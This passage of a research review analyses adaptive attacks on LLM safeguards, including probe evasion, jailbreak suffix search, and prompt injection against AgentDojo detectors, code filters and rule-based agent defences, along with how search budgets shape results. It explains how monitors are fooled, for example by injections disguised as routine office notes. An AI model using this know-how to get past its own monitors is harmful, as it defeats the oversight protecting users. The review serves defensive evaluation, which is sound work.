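It helped more to train the model itself so that a fixed probe could read it more reliably. The attack then took 16,384 search steps, or about ten hours on one GPU, up from 256 steps and ten minutes. The probe still caught nothing by the end of the attack, but the model gave harmful answers only 35% of the time, down from 95%.

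Hiding activations can also make the answer worse. In another experiment, the attack made Gemma 2 2B write database queries without triggering a detector for that kind of code. The model still wrote queries, but more of them were wrong when the attack had to evade detectors at more layers. An attacker who needs a difficult task done correctly may face the same problem.

### JBShield's 0% and what happened to it

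*JBShield* (2025) describes a detector that reads two signals from the activations. The toxic signal indicates harmful content, and the jailbreak signal indicates an attempt to get around refusal training. The detector flags a request only if both signals exceed their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by keeping either one below its threshold.

JBShield's developers ran an adaptive test in which they changed GCG's objective to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. They reported 0% attack success on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that the original paper doesn't describe this objective in detail and that they found no public code for it.

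They attacked the same model with full access to its weights and the defence. The table shows their results for different search targets. They report success as a share of the suffixes the search produced, and the last column converts this to a count out of all 100 requests.

| Target of the search | Suffixes produced | Success per suffix | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
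| Jailbreak signal only | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Toxic signal only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic signal | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest, but it succeeded on no more requests than the attack on the toxic signal alone. Its percentage is higher because they exclude the requests for which the search found no suffix. Both attacks succeeded more often than the original 0%. When they recalibrated the detector with different amounts of data and attacked it again each time, the combined attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of 100 requests.

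JBShield's second component alters the activations to steer the model back towards refusing. With it in place, the combined attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests.

### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack changed the activations at the layer it targeted but had less control over later layers. They built a detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to look for this inconsistency. It measures how closely the activations align with a "refusal direction", calculated from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Measuring this at three layers for each of the last five tokens gives 15 numbers. RTV flags a request if these numbers are far from both the usual pattern for harmless requests and the pattern for plain harmful ones. It therefore lets plain harmful requests through, and the model itself has to refuse them.

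With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81%. Derya and Sunar then tried two new attacks that assumed full knowledge of RTV, on 100 requests each. The attacks succeeded on 4% and 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

The 7% would be impressive if the attack had been aimed properly, but the published formula suggests that it wasn't. The loss for the first attack is

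−cos(r, h) + λ / (d² + ε)

Here r is the refusal direction, h the activations at layer 18, d the distance from the harmless pattern and ε a tiny constant. The search minimises the loss, and the fraction shrinks as d grows, so the second term as printed pushes the prompt away from the harmless pattern and makes detection more likely. The paper describes the term as pulling the prompt towards that pattern. The second attack uses the same term.

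The term also had little influence. Derya and Sunar set λ to 0.1, so the fraction is 0.025 at a distance of 2 and 0.001 at a distance of 10, while the cosine can range from −1 to 1. They chose 0.1, the smallest of the five values they tried, because it worked best in a pilot. The smallest value would be expected to work best if the term was hurting the attack.

The paper attributes the low success rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. In its measurements, though, harmless requests have a positive cosine at layer 18, which the first term of the attack formula already rewards. The formula may be misprinted and the code correct. Until someone checks, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV resists an attacker who knows how it works.

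RTV also has trouble with attacks that weren't designed for it. It caught only 58% of PAIR's fluently worded prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, which had the advantage of seeing examples from each family of attack beforehand. Both adaptive attacks on RTV used suffixes, but an attacker would do better to start from PAIR's prompts, which already pass 42% of the time. All the tests used a single model.

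### What an attacker needs

Few of these attacks would work as they stand against a closed model, where the user can only send text and read the reply.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Possible through an ordinary interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey, added lists of numbers | Weights, and a way to feed in numbers instead of text | No |
| Bailey, text suffix | Output probabilities and the detector's score | Rarely |
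| Derya and Sunar, text suffix | Weights and the detector's settings | Only after preparing it on a copy of the model |
| Kramár, long prompt | Nothing beyond the interface | Yes |

Bailey's strongest result shows that a model can give harmful answers while its activations look harmless, but it does not show that an attacker could find words that make this happen. Derya and Sunar's suffixes, like Brown's, are text that an attacker could prepare on a downloaded model. Neither study tested whether a suffix made for one model also works on a different, closed model. Bailey and colleagues point out that a real attacker often learns only whether the monitor blocked the request, and they leave attacks under that condition to future work.

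An attacker without the model's weights can still search for inputs that fool a probe. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which an ordinary language model is given a description of the probe, proposes inputs, and revises them after each round of feedback. The method needs no gradients or training. However, it attacks only the probe, not the whole pipeline, and the probe in this paper was meant to detect high-stakes conversations, not harmful requests.

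### Probes in deployed products

Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They compared their selected probe, which reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompted checker that uses the same model. The table therefore shows results for two kinds of self-check on the same inputs.

| Input | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
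|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks but much worse on rewritten requests. A developer who tested only known jailbreaks would have picked the probe as the more secure of the two.

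Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests "adaptive red teaming", but the attack was quite limited. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story once and did not try again if the probe caught it. The researchers had started with a method that revised its prompts after feedback, but dropped it because it did little better. They also used an automated search to improve the rewriting instructions. An attacker who kept trying after each failure would probably get past the probe more than 42.5% of the time. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

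They also tested a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either checker alone, although the margins of error were wide. An adaptive attacker can avoid the stronger checker, because a request with a low enough probe score never reaches it.

Anthropic's deployed design has a similar first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, according to the United Nations University's summary, *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. The system needs about 1% extra compute, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.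 It refused 0.05% of production traffic, a hundredth of the false positive rate that RTV aims for.

People spent over 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's system, but no attack got answers as detailed as an undefended model's to all eight target questions. This is a much more demanding test than Google's single rewrite, because people can see which attempts fail and change their approach. But an attack that works on all eight questions is harder to find than one that works on a single question, which may be all an attacker wants. The testers faced the probe and the classifier together, so their failure doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks on its own.

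## Whether a different model or ordinary code makes a better checker

Anthropic's system backs up its probe with a separately trained classifier. A developer who distrusts self-checks altogether could instead use a model from another family, a small classifier trained for the job, or a rule written in ordinary code. None of these shares weights with the model being defended, but the other model and the classifier still read the attacker's text and can be misled by it.

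| Checker | Shares the generator's weights | Can the attacker's wording mislead it? | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the generator | Yes | Yes | Whatever the generator understands |
| Model from another family | No, but it may make similar mistakes | Yes | Whatever it understands itself |
| Small trained classifier | No | Yes | Text that resembles its training data |
| Rule in code | No | No, but wording can avoid what the rule looks for | Whatever a programmer can specify exactly |

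### Separate detectors compared with a self-check

Nasr and colleagues attacked four separate detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of language model. Google's Model Armor is proprietary. For each of 80 scenarios, an automated search tried up to 800 planted texts and received the detector's verdict and confidence score for each one.

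They used the same kind of search on MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a neutral task, so the results allow a rough comparison between separate detectors and a defence that reuses the generator. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, and the last column shows the share of ordinary user tasks it completed.

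| Checker | Static attack | Adaptive attack | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against Prompt Guard, Protect AI and Model Armor, although their table lists two of these at 90%. The rate against PIGuard was lower, at 71%.

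MELON did about as well as three of the separate detectors, though it should have done clearly worse if shared weights were the main problem. With each of three other models as the agent, it stopped more attacks than Prompt Guard and fewer than PIGuard. Unusually for a self-check, MELON never asks the model for a verdict, so these results may not carry over to checks that prompt the model for a yes or no. They do show that a developer can use a different model as the checker and still have most of the weakness.

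The agent completed only about half as many user tasks with PIGuard as without it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much but stopped far fewer attacks, so indiscriminate blocking alone doesn't explain PIGuard's advantage. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay resistant if someone tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Many of the successful attack texts read like routine office notes. A detector given only the note has little evidence of an attack, and one strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of genuine mail. A checker also needs the user's request, whichever model it runs on.

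Larger models from another family are also vulnerable to attacks aimed at them, as McKenzie and colleagues found with their Gemma 2 checkers. In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) got harmful answers past separate guard models, including some they couldn't access directly. A checker from another family still has the advantages of sharing fewer mistakes with the generator and having separate weights. How much protection this adds would depend on how well a copy of the generator did as the checker against an equally determined attack.

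### A filter written in code

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences that rely on a model alongside one that relies on code in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) containing three secrets, including an access token. An attacker built on the same model tried to extract the secrets, making ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, it kept the highest-scoring attacks and rewrote them.

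The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. An answer scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. The table shows how many rounds passed before a single answer scored at least 0.90, which required all three secrets or nearly everything else that earned points.

| Defence | What enforces it | Rounds to a score of 0.90 |
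|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9 |
| Screening of user messages | Code, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | The generator | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | The generator | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | The generator | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | The generator | 277 |
| All of the above combined | Code and Gemini | Not reached in 500 |
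| Output filter | Code | Not reached in 500 |
| All of the above plus the output filter | Code and Gemini | Not reached in 500 |

The message screen includes the study's only self-check, in which Gemini judges messages meant for Gemini. The screen was the first defence to fail, after 39 rounds, while the written rules failed after 49. That gap is too small to rank the screen below the rules, since a second campaign could easily reverse the order.

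Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. This is true of the five they tested individually. The combination without an output filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst answer scored 0.10, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30. The attacker therefore got the bot's name or some phrases from the instructions, but no secret that the scorer could detect.

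The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 across the two configurations with the filter, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the number for each.) The filter blocks any answer that contains pieces of the system prompt, and the scorer looks for pieces of the system prompt in whatever gets through. The filter would almost certainly block any answer that the scorer would count as a leak, so the test was very likely to find no leaks whatever the attacks were.

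Deep and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could pass the filter and still score zero if it encoded a secret or spelled it out one character at a time. The overlap between the filter and the scoring also weakened their attacker, which used the same score to decide which attacks to build on. Every attack against the filter scored zero, so the attacker couldn't use the score to tell which were more promising. The 15,000 attacks show that the filter blocks what its developers programmed it to block, but they don't show that the secrets were safe.

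### What a rule can recognise

The researchers attribute the filter's success to the short list of values it has to look for. But a model can convey a secret in an unlimited number of ways. Their own attacker sometimes learned about a secret from changes in how the model refused, without the model ever printing it. The researchers also advise developers to keep secrets out of the prompt wherever possible, which is safer because the model can't reveal what it never receives.

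A rule works best when someone can write down exactly what must not happen. Nobody can do this for harmful chemistry or for advice on committing fraud. A list of forbidden words would miss reworded harmful answers and block harmless ones, so a defence against jailbreaks needs a model to judge meaning.

Code is more useful against prompt injection, where the harm is often an action. It can inspect the name and arguments of each tool call an agent makes. For example, a rule might allow payments only to accounts on a list.

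### Rules for an agent's actions

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, use "out-of-band" for defences that enforce rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. They work at LaunchSafe, which bases its security tools on this approach. They point out that developers have tested such defences mostly with static attacks, as they did with the detectors that later failed.

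Nasr and colleagues skipped one group of these defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have failed in most of their scenarios because the text arrives too late to change the plan. This protects the agent but limits what it can do. If a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar, the untrusted email has to influence the action. Some systems then ask the user to approve each step, and a user who sees too many requests may stop reading them.

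Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and tries four approaches:

- optimising text against the deployed monitor;
- making untrusted data look as if it came from a trusted source, where the attacker can influence the labels;
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels, where information leaks through something the rules don't cover, such as an error message.

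The tester reports successful attacks together with the tasks the agent still completes, the number of approval requests and the extra computation.

For the first run, the researchers chose Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. They ran three groups of AgentDojo tasks three times each. The attack columns show the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the injected task.

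| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed under the standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

The banking tasks are the best evidence for Progent, since successful attacks fell by nine-tenths and the agent completed as many user tasks as before. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many, so attacks may have fallen partly because it did less. We can't judge Progent's security from the workspace tasks, because the attack failed there even without a defence. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

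Code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent reads new data. In this run that model was also Qwen2.5-7B, so the defence depended partly on the model it was protecting. The adaptive attack targeted this weakness by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

The more gently worded attack succeeded less often on average than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording persuaded the agent less, and that this outweighed its advantage with the model that writes the rules. Counting only the more successful attack on each group of tasks raises the mean success rate from 2.6% to 4.8%. The researchers describe the run as preliminary. Their protocol calls for many attacks, but they tried only one handwritten template. They also tried no attack that relied only on actions the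 rules already allow, such as getting an agent with permission to send email to send a misleading one.

### Guaranteed actions and measured answers

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what code can guarantee from what a model usually gets right. Each input has a trust level based only on its source, such as the developer, the user, a document or the web. Code uses these levels to decide which task the model performs and whether an outside action may go ahead. It ignores what the inputs say, so no wording can change its decisions. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations of a finite version of the system and proved that the result extends to any number of inputs.

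The guarantee holds only if every input has the right label and nobody has tampered with the code. It also covers only the decision to act, so untrusted text can still affect what the model writes and, presumably, the contents of an action that the code has properly authorised.

The system relies on the model for the written answer. Gemma 4 26B first rewrites each less trusted input as plain facts, leaving out any commands, and then answers from the rewritten versions. The model that writes the answer therefore cleans its own input, whereas in a self-check it would judge that input. The rewriting raised the share of static attacks that failed from 27% to 94%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded had mild effects, such as a haiku in place of the summary the developer had asked for.

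In the adaptive tests, a different model, Gemma 4 31B, attacked 30 scenarios with a budget of ten, which apparently means ten tries at each. The defence held in 87% of scenarios, whether the attacker knew the design or saw only the outputs. A third attack, which spread its text over several inputs, never succeeded. None of the attacks triggered an unauthorised action.

The fall from 94% to 87% may be larger than it looks, because with 30 scenarios the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from 70% to 95%. The first figure is also a share of single attempts, while the second is a share of scenarios that withstood the whole search. If each static attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten of them would succeed at least once in 46% of scenarios. The adaptive attacks succeeded in 13%. Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, so 46% is too high an estimate, but the gap suggests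 that the adaptive attacks were weak. Shkolnikov designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and invites others to attack it.

### Whether spotting an attack is easier than resisting it

Anyone who adds a checker hopes that recognising an attack is easier than building a model that responds correctly despite it. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two problems are closely linked for image classifiers.

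Take a system that can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust around an original image x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always gives a label and is right for every alteration up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the altered image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
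2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system labels it correctly. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

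Reviewers can use this to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. On one standard set of images, a detector that copes with 90% of images at a distance of 8/255 implies a classifier that copes with 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier managed about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

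The second step of the construction is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so a fast detector might exist even where no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr is suspicious because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data.

The proof does not transfer easily to language models. It assumes that the attacker makes a limited change to an input and that the correct label stays the same. Someone attacking a chatbot can usually send any text, and changing one word can change the correct answer. The proof also counts rejecting an original input as an error, but refusing a plainly harmful request is correct. Prompt injection fits better, since there is an original document and a correct way to carry out the user's task. Even there, the theorem concerns the whole pipeline and applies equally whether the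 checker is a copy of the generator or a separate detector, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter's computing power limits what it can detect. Its main theorem concerns an input filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take little computation to create and a lot to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has time to open it and follow the request, but the filter does not, and can't tell the puzzle from an ordinary prompt.

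The theorem proves that this works for some model. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived, so the result doesn't show that any commercial model has the weakness. The theorem also doesn't fully support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. But a milder form of the problem does occur in practice, because a small filter may be unable to piece together the scattered questions that Cunningham's team describe.

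A full-sized copy of the generator isn't much faster than the generator, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, which gives a self-check a theoretical advantage over a small classifier. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe. They also prove two results that cover more powerful input filters, but only for a model that helps the attacker using a cryptographic key. In one result, the key is kept secret from the filter. A copy of the model would have the key, but it would be a poor checker if the original was working with attackers.

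Their theorem on output filters applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. It depends on harm that nobody can efficiently recognise from the answer, such as their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A payment to an account that isn't on the approved list is easy to recognise, and a rule in code can stop it however the attacker words the request.

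## How much search an adaptive test needs

A tester who knows the defence and aims at the whole pipeline still has to decide how many attacks to try. Shkolnikov's attacker had a budget of ten tries, while Deep's made up to 5,000 attacks on each configuration. A 5% success rate after ten tries is a much worse sign for a defence than the same rate after thousands.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

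1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by running it on the target and judging how close it came to the goal.
3. Select the promising candidates.
4. Update the way of proposing candidates, using what the scores revealed.

The second step is the hardest against a pipeline. If the attacker learns only whether each try succeeded, every candidate looks equally bad until the first success, and the search is little better than guessing. To avoid this, Nasr and colleagues had a separate language model read the target's responses and rate each candidate from 1 to 10. A pipeline that replaces every blocked answer with the same refusal gives such a model less information for rating candidates.

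Attacks differ mainly in how they propose candidates and how they update after scoring them. Gradient searches such as GCG use the model's weights to calculate each change. An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model write variations on the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a language model to write candidates by rewarding it for those that score well. People can also do every step themselves. The table combines the experience of Nasr and colleagues with the review of attack methods in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

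| Search | Access it needs | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weights | 256,000 queries for one short suffix in the original GCG | Poor on text, and worse on large recent models |
| Evolutionary | The target's replies | Up to 800 queries per scenario in Nasr's tests | Good, but results vary a lot between runs |
| Reinforcement learning | At minimum, whether each try succeeded | Training an attacker model | Good, but the attacks tend to be alike |
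| Human | The ordinary interface | Time and prize money | The best overall, but skill varies widely |

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

For each of the 12 defences they tested, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Six of the defences have a checker. These are the four separate detectors, plus DataSentinel and MELON. The other six have no checker and are meant to make the generator itself harder to mislead.

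| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Evolutionary | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
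| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | Evolutionary | 96% |

The rates aren't comparable across rows, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test. They checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated search can find attacks that score well without achieving the goal.

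The figures for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Nasr and colleagues report that the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, but their table gives 47% and 69% with GPT-5 Mini. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios and the static attack in none, so a developer who added any defence to that model and tested it with the static attack would have measured a perfect result. The researchers believe several searches run in parallel would also achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't try this.

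When the search succeeded, it was usually quick. The median number of queries to the first success was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for undefended GPT-5 Mini, and MELON raised these to 20 and 110. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they make the attack look faster than it was.

### People and automated search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. They compared the participants directly with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. The search, using up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

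This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. It is fairer to say that one run of this search was about as good as a strong individual. Several fresh runs would probably have closed some of the gap, since results varied a lot between runs. Extending a single run would have helped less, because most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

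The participants also didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. They adapted to the responses they saw, but the 2018 definition of an adaptive attack requires knowledge of the defence. People who had read the papers might have needed fewer tries.

The competition's results also include the share of all submissions that succeeded, but this is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. Prompt Guard can't have helped the attackers, so the difference must come from who submitted attacks and how hard they tried.

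### What repeated tries do to a success rate

If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 100 tries 63% of the time. But a 1% average can hide large differences between targets. Suppose half the targets have a 2% chance per try and the other half can't be beaten. The first-try rate is still 1%, but the share of targets beaten rises more slowly and never passes 50%.

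| Tries per target | Every target at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A test with ten tries per target could hardly tell these two defences apart, even though one eventually fails on every target and the other protects half of its targets.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, follow the same pattern as the last column. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rate was fairly close to this with ten attempts but much lower with 100, so some cases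 were evidently much harder than others. Extrapolating from the first attempt would therefore have exaggerated the risk.

### Tries that learn from earlier ones

The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because an adaptive attacker's later tries should be better than the first. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks another model that has a task to do and rules to follow. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles.

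| Defending model | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round. (Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0% for the longer budget.) For Opus and GPT-5.4, the first-round rate was zero, so no formula applied to it could have predicted the later rate.

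More rounds give the attacker more chances and information. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. Across three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts, the attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 battles and the one without won none of 36. A tester who sends 15 unrelated attacks could report that a defence is completely safe when an attacker who learns would win more than a third of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covered only three scenarios.

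Memory also helped the defending model. When it had the earlier rounds in its context, attack success fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. An attacker with instructions tailored to this arrangement won 8 of 54, so the tailored attack was apparently weaker. A deployed service can't rely on this protection if an attacker can open a new session for each attempt.

Six of the 21 scenarios produced no successes, and one, in which the model had to protect a password, accounted for 9 of the 25 successes against Opus. The overall success rate against Opus, 7.9%, is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in either the six scenarios or the password scenario.

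Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 input sequences that had succeeded as attacks. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had first succeeded against, but in only 11.8% on the other two. A developer who tests a new model with attacks saved from an old one is therefore mostly measuring how poorly those attacks transfer.

### A stronger attacker with a larger budget

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when the attacker improves. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to carry out a user's request and one tool returns text the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent makes a particular tool call, unrelated to the request, with almost exactly the right details. The call is usually harmless, so the test measures whether the model follows instructions it should ignore, not whether it recognises danger.

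Sixteen copies of the attacking model search together in eight teams of two. They share notes and have access to one another's best attempts. Each copy may test 20 candidates per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
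|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon was the most robust model, and a tester who used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found no weakness in it with 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget. If the later queries had been only as productive as the first 150, the success rate with the full budget would have been about 26%. Unlike Nasr's search, this one hadn't levelled off, so 34% is probably not its limit.

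A count of queries per scenario can also leave out much of the search. In most of these tests, the attackers started with strategies that Kurakin and colleagues had collected by running the evaluation repeatedly on an older Gemini model. These strategies made little difference when Argon was the attacker. Letting Argon carry lessons from one scenario to the next helped far more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of Argon's attacks when Argon began with no strategies and kept none, but 5% when Argon could save what had worked. The limit was 150 queries per scenario in both cases, but when Argon could save strategies, it could draw on queries from the previous 99 scenarios by the time it reached the last one.

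These results don't cover a full pipeline, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and other outside defences. They left those defences on in one smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, where the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That test also used a different attacker, different goals and a much smaller budget, so it doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

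### Whether a standard attack can be adaptive

If results depend this much on the attacker, readers can't compare two papers unless both use the same attacker. Researchers who study image classifiers largely solved this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalent for jailbreaks.

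Their attack trains a small language model to write jailbreaks. The small model writes several prompts for each harmful request, the target answers, and a scoring model rates how harmful the answers are. Training then makes the small model more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats. The attack needs only the target's replies, so it can run against a whole pipeline without changes.

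Every attack in the comparison could sample up to 512 answers from the target for each request. On Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, the new attack succeeded on 62% of the requests used in training, and the best of seven other attacks succeeded on 32%. Adding a separate detector reduced these rates to 35% and 13%. All these figures depend on the scoring model, and Limbach and colleagues found by hand-labelling that scoring models can greatly overstate success.

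Limbach and colleagues call their attack "adapting" and reserve "adaptive" for an attack that someone designs against a particular defence. Their attack targets the whole pipeline and gets feedback from it, so it counts as adaptive on two of the five questions that separate adaptive attacks from others. But it doesn't use knowledge of how the defence works, and nobody changes the method when it fails, so it is still a generic optimised attack, though an unusually strong one.

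In one experiment, an attacker did not need training feedback from its target. The researchers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash through a commercial interface whose provider runs an undisclosed detector. An attacker trained on that service succeeded on 85.0% of requests within 128 tries, while one trained only on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5%. The researchers suspect that the second attacker learned more because Qwen is easier to beat, so it earned rewards more often.

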